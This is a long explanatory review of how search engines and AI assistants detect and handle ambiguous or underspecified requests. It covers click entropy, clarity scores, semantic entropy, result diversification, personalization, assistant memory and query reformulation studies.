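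Min and colleagues counted every answer a careful reader could defend, even if few people would want it. Most people who ask when a film came out presumably want the date it reached cinemas, so the date of the premiere would barely affect click entropy. The search logs also include many queries that just name a website, whereas AmbigQA contains only factual questions. The count also depends on how thorough the workers are, since a second worker can find an answer the first one missed.

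Researchers also disagree about which differences between answers make a question ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. By this definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. The definition also makes 206 AmbigQA questions unambiguous that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous. For one of them, about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, the different answers were a peak, a state and a country.

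The right figure depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An assistant that answers a casual question in one sentence can reasonably ignore a reading that 1% of people intend, so shares based on clicks are the better guide. For an agent about to delete files, a rare reading may matter, so AmbigQA's way of counting is more appropriate.

### Signs that do not need clicks

Like the click-based classifiers of intent, click entropy requires many people to type the same words, which rarely happens with long requests to an assistant. Even in the 2006 log, where popular queries recurred often, Clough and colleagues could score only 14,909 queries, which made up 28% of all entries. Counting dictionary senses is possible for a unique request, but it was a poor guide to ambiguity even for single words.

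*Quantifying Query Ambiguity* (Cronen-Townsend and Croft, 2002) proposes a clarity score that needs no clicks or repeated queries. The score compares the words in the documents that a query finds with the words in the whole collection. Documents about one topic use certain words far more often than usual, while the vocabulary of documents covering many topics looks more like the collection's.

To calculate the score, a program first gathers the documents that contain at least one word of the query. It then averages their word frequencies, giving more weight to documents that match the query better. The result is P(w|Q), the probability of word w in text associated with query Q. The program compares this with P(w|C), the word's probability in the collection as a whole:

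clarity = Σ P(w|Q) log₂ [P(w|Q) / P(w|C)]

For example, a word that makes up 4% of the query's text and 0.5% of the collection adds 0.04 × log₂ 8 = 0.12 bits to the query's score. In one of the collections that Cronen-Townsend and Croft used, a request for predictions about the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, while "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37.

The score depends on the collection as well as the query. In a set of news articles from 1988, "World Cup" mostly returned chess tournaments, so someone looking for football needed to add "soccer". If the collection had no articles about the chess World Cup, the extra word would have made little difference.

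The clarity score helps predict whether a search will go well. Its rank correlation with average precision, which measures how near the top of the list the relevant documents appear, ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 across several sets of test queries. But the ten lowest-scoring queries in one set included "tourism" and "alternative medicine", which are broad topics with one meaning each. So the clarity score, like click entropy, doesn't separate ambiguous requests from underspecified ones.

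The score does work on a request that nobody has made before, and it can handle long requests, such as the 20-word one about lending rates. An assistant that searches the web before answering could use the same idea. The score is much less useful when someone asks an assistant to shorten a letter or tidy a folder, because there is no obvious set of documents to compare.

### Disagreement among a model's answers

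Disagreement among a language model's answers is the closest replacement for clicks. A program sends the model the same request several times, with some randomness in its word choice. The program then groups answers that mean the same thing and applies the entropy formula to the groups instead of to pages. Researchers call the result semantic entropy and have often used it to detect answers likely to be false.

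*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a variant in which five different models answer once each. If four answers match and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). The threshold for treating a request as unclear is 0.45, so one differing answer is enough.

So far this signal has performed poorly. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unambiguous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three small and mid-sized open models on two sets of text questions, and semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) obtained 0.54 on AmbigQA with another small model,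 and none of five other uncertainty measures exceeded 0.55.

### When answers vary for other reasons

Disagreement among a model's answers is a poor test for ambiguity, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give a different answer each time, which looks the same as switching between two readings. Tests for missing knowledge have the same problem. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a formal proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that consistency-based measures are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question is unambiguous.

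A second model may be able to tell whether an LLM's answers conflict because the question is unclear, because the LLM lacks knowledge, or both. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests this by giving the second model the conflicting answers. When the researchers added clarifications to the questions, uncertainty fell sharply where the second model had attributed it to ambiguity. This is encouraging because a clarification should help most when the question was unclear.

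Answers can also vary when a question isn't ambiguous, as with the Colosseum. Lee and colleagues tested an entropy detector with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and the detector flagged nearly every question as ambiguous. Its F1 score was 49.7% on ambiguous questions and 2.4% on unambiguous ones. Their own method, which compares the answers in pairs using a model trained to recognise contradictions, scored 61.3% and 85.7% respectively.

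Part of that lead comes from training on other questions from the same dataset, which the entropy detector did not have. But the method also did better on a separate set of trivia questions (79.2% and 69.0%, against 66.8% and 6.8%), so looking for contradictions does improve on counting different answers.

Checking for contradictions reveals ambiguous requests, but it can also miss underspecified ones. Lee and colleagues count "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because many suggestions can be good at once. That is reasonable for a test of factual questions, but an assistant might give better advice if it knew whether the desk belonged to an illustrator or an accountant.

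### When a model gives the same answer every time

The opposite failure, consistent answers to an ambiguous question, is harder to notice. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will name Johansson every time, and that consistency will suggest that the question is clear.

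Tang and colleagues distinguish all the ambiguity in a question from the part that a given model can recognise and answer. Larger models could find more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, but even the strongest model they tested missed many of them.

Clicks come from many people, who bring different purposes to the same query. Ten samples from one model share the same knowledge and habits of interpretation, so they can agree on a reading that half of users wouldn't choose. This is the main weakness of using sampled answers in place of clicks.

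Using several models helps to some extent. On CLAMBER, a test in which half of the requests need clarification, Yang and colleagues flagged 31% of requests by sampling one model repeatedly and 61% by using five different models. On IN3, a set of mostly vague task instructions in which 88% need clarification, the figures were 34% and 73%. These totals don't show whether the right requests were flagged, and some of the extra disagreement may come from differences in what the models know.

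Another way to expose a hidden reading is to change the wording slightly and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues swap in synonyms, expand "who's" to "who is", or put "Hey so" in front of the question. They make these changes mechanically because a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and may remove the ambiguity. In one of their tests on questions about images, replacing the mechanical edits with a model's paraphrases cut the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64. The paraphrases also produced less disagreement between answers than no rewording did.

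Even the mechanical edits scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on text questions, though they reached 0.79 on one set of image questions. The detector still missed 164 ambiguous questions in that set, nearly all of them unclear about which object the person meant. For 69 of them, the model gave at most two different answers however the question was worded.

None of these methods would help the daughter who types "list the symptoms of dementia". Any competent model would give much the same list every time, even if the wording changed slightly. Her request has one meaning but leaves out a fact about her father's tablets.

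### Looking inside the model, or asking it

A model's internals may contain information about ambiguity even when its answers don't vary. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, far above the 0.54 for semantic entropy. It scored only 0.49 to 0.60 on their other two datasets, so it may have learned what is typical of ambiguous AmbigQA questions rather than a general sign of ambiguity. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers building on a closed commercial model don't have.

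Asking the model directly takes less computation, but it works badly with small models. When Chen and colleagues asked their small models whether a text question was ambiguous, the answers scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Larger models seem better at listing the possibilities. Tang and colleagues took 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, asked GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers to each, and compared each list with the valid answers the model was able to give. The lists had an average F1 of 46.9%, slightly better than the 44.8% from collecting 50 separate answers. On 100 questions with more carefully checked answers, the gap was wider: 68.5% against 61.8%.

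Their own method scored 49.3% on the larger set, a modest gain over one well-phrased request. The method writes a clarified question for each candidate answer, such as one that names the 1967 film, and keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. All the questions in this comparison were ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often a model would invent alternatives for a clear question. Even when models recognise an ambiguity, they often answer without asking about it.

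Combining signals gives the best results in judging whether a request needs clarification. Yang and colleagues compared the entropy of five models' answers with another model's direct judgement of whether the request lacked essential information. The two disagreed on 37% of CLAMBER requests, and a third model settled those cases. A small model trained on labels from entropy alone classified 48.6% of CLAMBER requests correctly, no better than chance. It reached 51.4% with labels from direct judgement alone and 62.0% with the combined labels.

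Further training raised the accuracy to 65.2%. An assistant that relied on this detector would still misjudge about one CLAMBER request in three, so it should weigh the detector's result together with the conversation so far and the consequences of a mistake.

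## Should a system pick one reading, cover several, or consider who is asking?

*Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2010) describes four ways a search engine can handle an ambiguous query. It can ignore the ambiguity and satisfy the person only by chance, guess the most plausible reading, ask the person which reading they meant, or show results for several readings. A fifth option is to use information about the person, because a reading that few people want may be the obvious one for a particular person.

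### Picking the most probable reading

The classic rule for ordering search results, the probability ranking principle, is to list documents by how likely each one is to be relevant or useful. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle is justified only under certain assumptions. He thought its major problem was that it treats each document independently of the rest.

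Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car, 30% want the animal, and 10% want something else, and that a good page satisfies 80% of the people who want its subject. A good page about the car then has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of satisfying a random searcher, while a good page about the animal has a 24% chance. An engine that ranks each page by this chance puts every good car page above every good animal page. It also ranks a mediocre car page above the good animal pages, even if that page would satisfy only 41% of the people who want the car, because 0.6 × 0.41 = 24.6%. If the engine has ten such car pages, the first screen of results will all be about the car.

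Each of those probabilities is correct on its own. But people who wanted the car have almost certainly found what they wanted before they reach the tenth car page, so that page helps hardly anyone, and people who wanted the animal have still found nothing. The principle works well when there is room for only one result, since no earlier result can make that one redundant.

### When a wrong guess is worse than no guess

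In the early 1990s, several researchers tried to improve search with programs that decided which sense each word had in a query or document. The need seemed clear from cases like that of one online news service, whose managers found that people who searched for "major", meaning the British prime minister John Major, also got articles about army majors and major events. But *Retrieving with good sense*, Sanderson's survey of this research, reports that Voorhees tried the idea on five test collections and got worse results on all of them.

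Nobody knew how accurate the disambiguation programs were, so it was hard to tell what had gone wrong. In 1994, Sanderson, in *Word Sense Disambiguation and Information Retrieval*, avoided this problem by creating the ambiguity himself. He took 22,173 Reuters news articles and joined randomly chosen words, so that every "banana" and every "kalashnikov" became "banana/kalashnikov". The search program could no longer tell them apart, but Sanderson knew which word had originally stood in each place, so he could restore the original words with any error rate he chose.

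The ambiguity alone did surprisingly little harm. Fusing words in groups of ten cut the number of distinct words from about 40,000 to 4,000, but performance suffered badly only for queries of one or two words. In longer queries, the other words make the meaning clear. An article that contains "mammal", "flying", "vampire" and "bat" is unlikely to be about sport.

Mistakes in resolving the ambiguity did much more damage. With words fused in groups of five, choosing the right word 75% of the time gave worse results than leaving every group unresolved. At 90% accuracy, results were about the same as with no resolution, with a small gain for one- and two-word queries. Sanderson concluded that a program for resolving word senses had to be highly accurate to be of any use. In his experiments on several collections, error rates of 20% to 30% could make results as bad as or worse than leaving the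 ambiguity alone.

The likely reason is that an engine that leaves "bat" unresolved returns articles about both the animal and the sporting equipment, so the right ones are still in the list. If the engine wrongly settles on the sporting sense, it removes the articles about the animal that the user wanted. Most programs of the time could not reach 90% accuracy. One of the best, trained on 192,000 hand-labelled examples, chose the right sense 63.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for always choosing a word's most common sense.

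The 90% figure doesn't apply in every case. Sanderson's fused words had unrelated meanings, but the senses of real words are often close, so confusing them may matter less. His survey also describes an experiment in which Gonzalo and colleagues represented words by groups of synonyms. With 30% of senses wrong, their system ranked the right document first in 54.4% of searches, slightly more than the 52.6% it achieved without choosing between senses. With 60% wrong, it did so in 49.1%.

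An assistant in 2026 has little trouble with "bat" in a full sentence. It also can't leave the word ambiguous, which worked so well in Sanderson's experiments. When it writes one answer about bats, it chooses a meaning, even if it doesn't notice the choice. His threshold therefore doesn't carry over, but an assistant still has good reason not to discard a reading earlier than necessary. If somebody asks for "jaguar top speed", it can search the web for those exact words and check the results before settling on the car.

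### Covering several readings

Search researchers call it diversification when an engine fills its list with results for several readings. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, gave it a precise goal: maximise the probability that the average user finds at least one useful result among those shown. They wrote that probability as

P(S|q) = Σ_c P(c|q) [1 − Π_d (1 − V(d|q,c))]

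- q is the query, and S is the set of results that the engine shows.
- c is one possible reading of the query. Agrawal and colleagues used subject categories, such as technology.
- P(c|q) is the probability that somebody who types q intends reading c. Over all readings, these probabilities add up to 1.
- d is one result in S.
- V(d|q,c) is the probability that result d satisfies somebody who types q and intends c.

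The term 1 − V is the chance that one result fails such a person. The Π multiplies these chances for all the results shown, which gives the chance that they all fail. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The Σ then adds up this chance of success across the readings, weighting each reading by how many people intend it.

In the "jaguar" example, suppose the probability is 0.6 for the car and 0.3 for the animal, and V is 0.8 for a page about the right subject and 0 for any other. If the engine shows two results, both about the car, the score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.576. With one page about the car and one about the animal, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding more car pages can't raise the score to 0.72, because they would satisfy at most the 60% of searchers who wanted the car.

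The formula doesn't always favour variety. If the pages were poor, with V = 0.3, a second car page would add 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126 to the score and a first animal page only 0.09, because most people who wanted the car would still be looking for a decent page. With these two readings, the animal page adds more only when V is above 0.5. The better a system answers each reading, the stronger the case for moving on to the next one.

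Agrawal and colleagues explain why showing results in proportion to demand can work badly. If 60% of people who search for "Flash" want Adobe's media player, a proportional engine would give the player six of the ten results, but the five after the official Adobe site would add very little.

Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, so they used a simple procedure that repeatedly picks the result that adds most to the score, then reduces the weight of the readings it serves. When every result serves only one reading, this finds the best set. Otherwise, its score is at least 63% of the best possible. In one of their examples, 70% of people intend the first reading, yet three of the five chosen results serve the second, because the first had one fairly good page and several weak ones, while the second had three decent pages.

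The method depends on how many people intend each reading, which an engine can only estimate. It also assumes that results for the same reading fail independently. But two pages that copy the same article will fail the same people, so adding more results for one reading often helps even less than the formula implies.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method by reordering the top 50 results from a commercial search engine. The new order scored better than the results of all three engines they compared it with, but the method and the score relied on the same estimates of what people wanted. For a fairer test, they had seven crowd workers judge each of 200 queries. Each worker chose one of three readings and rated results for it. The workers disagreed on the reading of more than 70% of the queries. The reordered list still scored higher, by 0.5 to 2.2 points out of 100. Agrawal and colleagues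 described even one point as difficult to gain, but a person searching would probably not notice the difference.

### The TREC Web Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards agency NIST, gives many research groups the same queries and documents and has assessors judge what they return. This leaves the groups less freedom than they have when testing their own methods on their own data. TREC's traditional "ad hoc" task follows the probability ranking principle, under which groups rank pages by their probability of relevance and each page counts independently of those above it (Clarke, Craswell and colleagues, 2011, *Overview of the TREC 2011 Web Track*).

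In 2009 the Web Track added a diversity task, in which a page scores lower if it repeats what the list already covers. According to Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff (2009) in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, the organisers chose the readings by sampling queries of medium popularity from a commercial engine's log for January 2009, then using clicks and related searches to find out what people who typed each query wanted. NIST turned 50 of the queries into topics with three to eight subtopics each.

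Some topics were ambiguous, such as "the current", which could mean a programme on Minnesota Public Radio, a newspaper in New Jersey, another in Hartford, or a magazine in San Antonio. Others were underspecified. People searching for "volvo" might want the company's home page, reviews of one model, a dealer, spare parts, or a lorry. The groups saw only the query, and assessors later checked the pages each group returned against every subtopic.

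Clarke and colleagues reported "mixed success". The main score, α-nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a list for covering new subtopics near the top. The best group searching a collection of 50 million pages scored 0.282 over the first ten results. The organisers also ran the queries through a major commercial search engine, kept only the pages that belonged to the collection, and got 0.369. The commercial engine may have used diversification too, and it had far more data about links and clicks, so its higher score doesn't show that diversification is useless. But lists with more relevant pages also tended to cover more subtopics, so an engine can achieve much of this coverage just by finding good pages.

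Santos and colleagues used the same queries to separate the two effects. BM25, a standard formula for matching queries to documents, scored 0.186. They then reordered its results with a method that balances a page's fit to the whole query against its fit to subtopics the list hasn't yet covered. This raised the score by 22%, to 0.227. Their simulation of the method of Agrawal and colleagues scored only 0.119. Although they were simulating a competing method, the gap is plausible. Their own method worked best on BM25 results when about 85% of the weight stayed on ordinary relevance, which limits the damage if the program wrongly counts a reading as already satisfied.

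The researchers gave both methods the official subtopics, which no real engine has. When Santos and colleagues used suggestions from three commercial search engines instead, the method never beat plain BM25 over the first ten results, and with one engine's suggestions its score fell to 0.158. It did better with two other matching formulas, though not with every set of suggestions. Diversification evidently depends on knowing which readings to cover. Language models are still weak at this and often miss plausible answers to an ambiguous question.

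### How much do people's wants differ?

Diversification gives everyone who types the same query the same results. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) asked how much searchers lose as a result. Their example is "CHI", which to them meant research on computer-human interaction. A search instead returned share prices for an investment fund, pages about Chicago, and advice on balancing one's natural energy through acupuncture. An engine that knew they were computer scientists could have put the reading they meant first without showing the other three.

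In one study, Microsoft employees rated at least 40 results per query, shown in random order, according to what each person wanted. This gave 699 sets of ratings for 119 queries. Some people plainly meant different things by the same query. For "cancer", one wanted information about treatments and another about the star sign.

People also disagreed when they seemed to want the same thing. Three employees who chose the query "Microsoft" said in nearly identical words that they wanted information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 seemed relevant to at least one of them. At least two of them gave the same rating to only six of those 26, and all three gave the same rating only to the company's home page.

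The three people may have wanted different information without saying so. Many participants described their aim by repeating the query, so that "UW" became "information about UW", which doesn't show whether they meant Washington or Wisconsin. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since one person can call a page "relevant" and another "highly relevant" even if they want the same thing. The study can't separate these explanations, and its participants all worked for one company.

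Teevan and colleagues concluded that there was a large gap between what search engines returned and what they could return by tailoring results to each person. Part of any such gap comes from poor ranking rather than a lack of tailoring. In their example of two people searching for "slr digital camera", the engine's list scored an average of 0.38, where 1 means the results are in the best possible order for each person. The best single list for both would have scored 0.97, so nearly all the improvement for this pair was available without knowing who was asking. A good single list is harder to make for more people, or for people who want entirely different things.

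The amount of disagreement also varies a lot between queries. *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* (Teevan, Dumais and Liebling, 2008) found that some queries mean the same thing to everyone who types them, while others come from people who want quite different results. This is a reason to personalise only some requests.

### When personal history helps

*A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies* (Dou, Song and Wen, 2007) tested ways to personalize results using 12 days of Microsoft's MSN search logs from August 2006. The study used the first 11 days of logs from 10,000 users to try to predict clicks on the last day. Each strategy reordered the engine's top 50 results, and scored higher the closer it put the pages that people had clicked to the top.

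Two of the strategies used past clicks on the same query, either the person's own or those of the 50 users with the most similar interests. The other three used a profile of the person's interests, which the program built by sorting the pages they had clicked on into 67 broad topics.

| Evidence used to reorder the results | Score on all test queries |
|---|---|
| None (the engine's own order) | 69.5 |
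| The person's past clicks on the same query | 70.4 |
| Similar users' past clicks on the same query | 70.4 |
| Interest profile from the whole history | 66.7 |
| Interest profile from the current session | 66.8 |
| Both profiles combined | 68.6 |

The average gain from past clicks was small because most queries left little room for improvement. For 57% of the test queries, people had chosen only the top results, so no other order could be better. The gain was concentrated in queries with high click entropy, where clicks are spread across many results. The person's own past clicks improved the score by almost 24% in the highest-entropy group, while no strategy improved it by as much as half a percent in the lowest.

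Interest profiles improved the results for many queries but worsened them for more. In an example from Dou and colleagues, a sports fan who searches for "office" probably wants help with Microsoft's software, but a profile would move sports pages up the list. Profiles are also too coarse for a query like "free mp3 download", because nearly all the results belong to the same topic. In that case, the person's past clicks would show which site they prefer.

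More history didn't reliably solve the problem. The long-term profile improved as a person's record grew to about 70 queries, but became more erratic beyond about 80. Dou and colleagues blamed this partly on their method, which used everything a person had clicked, even clicks unrelated to the current query.

The test was also somewhat biased against profiles. People mostly click results near the top, so a strategy that promoted a better page from position 30 would get no credit if nobody had scrolled that far. Past clicks help mainly when someone repeats a query to find the same page again, as happened in about a third of the test queries. Past clicks can't help with a query that nobody in the data had made before.

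A richer profile can do better. Teevan and colleagues describe a personalised search system that compared results with the pages, emails and documents on a person's computer, and also used their browsing history. It raised the click-through rate. So the poor scores in the MSN test show that 67 topic weights are a crude summary of a person, not that interests are useless as evidence.

### Assistants with memory

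Many assistants can now keep memories of the user, as short notes or records of past conversations. When a new request arrives, the system selects some of these memories and gives them to the model with the request. The MSN results suggest that the system should not treat all memories the same way.

A record of what someone meant the last time they made the same request is like their past clicks. If a manager has twice explained that "the usual summary" means one page with the sales figures first, an assistant has good reason to assume the same the third time. An inferred interest is more like a profile. Knowing that the manager likes football helps very little in interpreting "the usual summary", and might lead an assistant to add football metaphors to a report for the board.

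When the daughter types "list the symptoms of dementia", an assistant with memory could use context that her request leaves out. If she had mentioned her father's new tablets last week, it could add a warning about them. The nursing student, with no such note in memory, would get the plain list. But if the daughter later wanted the same list for a quiz she was writing, the reminder about her father would be irrelevant and possibly upsetting.

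An irrelevant memory can do more harm in an answer than in a ranked list. The sports fan who searches for "office" can see the sports pages and scroll past them. Someone who asks an assistant for a holiday plan may get only quiet places because of a remark they made months ago, and never learn that there were other options. An assistant can reduce this risk by stating its assumption, such as "I've kept to quiet places, as you preferred last spring", so that the person can correct it in one message.

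Current models can judge whether a memory is relevant to a request, which the 2006 program didn't attempt. That should prevent many of the errors that Dou and colleagues saw, although a ranking experiment on old logs can't show how many. They compared each query's results with and without personal history, which revealed the queries that got worse as well as the average change. Developers could usefully run the same comparison with an assistant's memory on and off, including plenty of requests for which the memories are irrelevant, because memory can improve answers on average while making some worse.

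### When there is one answer instead of a list

An assistant can cover two readings without a list. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, it can reply "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state", which is eight words longer than replying "Tbilisi" alone.

Agrawal and colleagues could cover several interpretations without lengthening the page, because it lists ten results whatever they are about. People skim a list and skip what they don't need. In a written answer, every extra interpretation adds text, and people have to read at least part of it to find out that it isn't for them.

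Suppose 95% of people intend one reading and 5% the other. For every 100 people, adding ten words about the second reading helps five and gives the other 95 ten words they don't need, or 190 unwanted words per person helped. That is probably worthwhile if it saves the five from misunderstanding the answer. The figure is much higher if the second reading needs a full analysis of its own. Analytical answers in Search Arena averaged 393 words, and adding that many would mean nearly 7,500 unwanted words per person helped, compared with 393 if people were evenly split. When the answer is long and one reading is much more likely, it is usually better to answer that reading in full and mention the other in a clause, so that anyone who meant it can say so.

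Search Arena users generally preferred longer responses, but this is little evidence that they would welcome text on a subject they hadn't asked about. Extra text is more likely to be useful when a request is underspecified than when it is ambiguous. The TREC organisers assumed that someone who wanted one aspect of "volvo" might also be interested in the others, but that someone looking for the Minnesota radio programme had no use for a newspaper in Hartford. In 2011 they included the query "east ridge high school", which fits schools in Kentucky, Tennessee, Florida and Minnesota. A response with a paragraph on each school would be a poor answer for anyone who asked.

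Some requests allow only one output. A person who asks an agent to send a message or edit a file usually wants it done once. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two readings of a query are equally likely. One result satisfies 80% of people under either reading, and two others are each perfect for a different reading and useless for the other. Showing both specialized results satisfies everybody, but if there is room for only one result, the general one is best because it satisfies 80% of people rather than 50%.

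Some web pages cover more than one meaning of an ambiguous query. In *Building a Test Collection for Evaluating Search Result Diversity*, Liu, Song and colleagues took 50 ambiguous queries from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and had people judge about 213 web pages for each. About seven pages per query covered more than one meaning, and most of those came from dictionary or encyclopedia sites.

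An agent can sometimes take one action that works under more than one reading of a request. If "clear out the old photos" might mean deleting them or just getting them off the laptop, moving them to an external drive frees the space without destroying anything. But if "tell Sam the meeting has moved" could refer to either of two colleagues called Sam, the agent has no equivalent option. Messaging both would reach the right Sam, but the other might turn up at the wrong time for a different meeting, or learn about a meeting that was none of their business.

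If no single output suits both readings, an agent that must act without asking can do no better than choose the most probable one. This is the starting point of the probability ranking principle. If a search engine guesses the meaning of "jaguar" with 60% accuracy, four people in ten have to search again. The formula would give the same score to a 60% guess about which Sam to message, because it counts every failure equally, even though messaging the wrong person can do more harm than a repeated search.

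## What do clicks, rephrased requests and silence reveal about a misreading?

When a search engine misreads a query like "jaguar", the person usually types another one, which is evidence of how the engine misread the first. Clicking a result or giving up the search is evidence too, but people can do any of these things for reasons other than a misreading.

### Kinds of rewording

Lau and Horvitz (1999), in *Patterns of Search*, read 4,690 of the queries sent to the search engine Excite on 16 September 1997 and labelled each by how it related to the same person's previous query. The person might have narrowed the topic, broadened it, reworded the query without doing either, asked for another page of results, or started a new topic. Most queries were new topics or requests for more results, and relatively few people reworded anything.

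Huang and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*, used a much larger log of about 36 million queries, released by AOL in August 2006. They wrote a program that compares each query with the one before it and recognises 13 types of reformulation. The table shows five of them, with the median time between the two queries. The last column is an interpretation.

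| What the person does | Example | Median gap | What it suggests about the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows by adding words | "eastlake home" → "eastlake home price index" | 63 seconds | The query left out a detail, or the results gave the person a new idea |
| Broadens by removing words | "yahoo stock price" → "price yahoo" | 68 seconds | The query was too specific |
| Corrects the spelling | "reformualtion" → "reformulation" | 22 seconds | The engine took a typing error literally |
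| Expands an acronym | "pda" → "personal digital assistant" | 42 seconds | The engine may have chosen another meaning |
| Substitutes a related word | "easter egg search" → "easter egg hunt" | 73 seconds | The topic was right but the results could be better |
| Changes topic | | about 40 minutes | The person succeeded, or gave up |

Huang and Efthimiadis read 9,091 pairs of consecutive queries from 100 users, leaving out exact repeats, and judged 27.3% of the second queries to be reformulations. Their program flagged about 17.5% of the non-repeated queries in the full log, but it had missed 39% of the reformulations they found by hand. Correcting for those misses raises the program's figure to about 28%.

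The paper gives no count for each type, and the reformulations its program missed would have distorted any count. In a sample of 200 missed reformulations, 108 were complete rephrasings, such as "easy raspberry mousse" followed by "cool whip mousse". A program that compares words can't easily tell that these queries belong together. People can struggle too, because someone who searches for "american airlines" and then "delta airlines" may be comparing fares or may have finished with the first airline.

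### One session, step by step

Lau and Horvitz print three lines from the Excite log in which one person searches for "rhubarb" at 14:43:32, then for "rhubarb pie" at 14:45:34 and again at 14:48:36.

The second query narrows the first. Excite had probably returned pages about rhubarb in general, a reasonable response to an underspecified query, when the person wanted pie. Or perhaps the person first wanted to read about the plant, did so for two minutes, and then became interested in pie. A duplicate query in this log usually means that somebody asked for the next page of results, though it can look like a fault. So by then the engine was returning pages on the right subject, and the person either disliked the first page or wanted more recipes to choose from. The extract ends there and doesn't show whether the person used any of the recipes.

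Changing "jaguar" to "jaguar habitat" also adds one word, but it is much stronger evidence of a misreading when it comes right after a click on a carmaker's site. The type of reformulation therefore means little without the clicks and the timing.

Huang and Efthimiadis found the same in the AOL log. Spelling corrections and acronym expansions mostly came after a query with no clicks, and they were among the changes most likely to lead to a click on the next query. When people substituted a related word after a query that had led to a click, the new query led to a click three times as often as it didn't. When the first query had no clicks, the new one usually had none either. People who substitute words seem mostly to be exploring a subject that the engine has already identified correctly.

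Huang and Efthimiadis also report that when people clicked a result both before and after rewording a query, the second click was on average higher up the list, by 3.19 places after they added words and by 1.03 after they corrected spelling. A higher click doesn't by itself show that rewording helped, because clicks also rose by 1.91 places when the new query was on an unrelated topic. People tend to work down one list and then start near the top of the next, whatever it contains. Compared with that baseline, adding words gained little more than one place, and correcting spelling gained nothing.

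### Why people click the first result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions, one of which asked for the home page of Michael Jordan, the statistician. In the first round, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, they looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

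That could mean that Google had put the better result first. To test this, the researchers changed the order for some students in a second round. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges decided which results looked more promising.

With the results in their normal order, students who clicked only one of the top two chose the first in 19 of 20 cases where it was the better one. When the second was better, they chose it in 2 of 7 cases with the normal order and 7 of 17 with the top two swapped, or 9 of 24 overall. The samples are small, but the difference between 19 of 20 and 9 of 24 is too large to blame on chance. Joachims and colleagues called this preference for the first result trust bias, because people rely on the engine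 to have put the best result first.

They also found that people click worse results when the list is poorly ordered. Judges had ranked the results from best to worst, starting at 1. The average rank of the results that students clicked was 2.67 with the normal or swapped order and 3.27 with the reversed order. A click therefore shows only that a result looked good enough compared with the others the person had noticed.

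Clicks are more useful as comparisons. Someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and preferred the third, despite its lower rank. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges in 80.8% of cases, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges, and they stayed about as accurate when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. Joachims and colleagues (2007) later found that such comparisons also work across a series of reworded queries.

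An assistant that gives one answer loses this evidence, because people can't skip that answer in favour of the next one down. If they use it, that may show only that they trust the assistant or that the answer looked plausible. Showing two answers side by side would restore the comparison, but few people would want to read two answers to every request.

### When silence means success

Search engineers used to treat a query with no click and no follow-up as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate on the results page has no reason to click, and called this good abandonment.

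"Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search" sampled abandoned queries, meaning those followed by neither a click nor another query for 24 hours, from a week of Google's logs in September and October 2008. It then assessed whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind each one. In the United States, such a page could have met the need for up to 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on PCs. The figures were 49.8% and 23.3% in China, and 32.3% and 19.0% in Japan.

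These are upper limits, because they include doubtful cases and queries that Google didn't answer. "Taxi fare nyc from la guardia" has a short answer, but the results page didn't give it. When Li and colleagues checked the results pages, between 8% and 15% of the abandoned queries in each sample could have been answered there but weren't. That leaves roughly 40% of the American phone queries with an answer clearly or possibly on the page.

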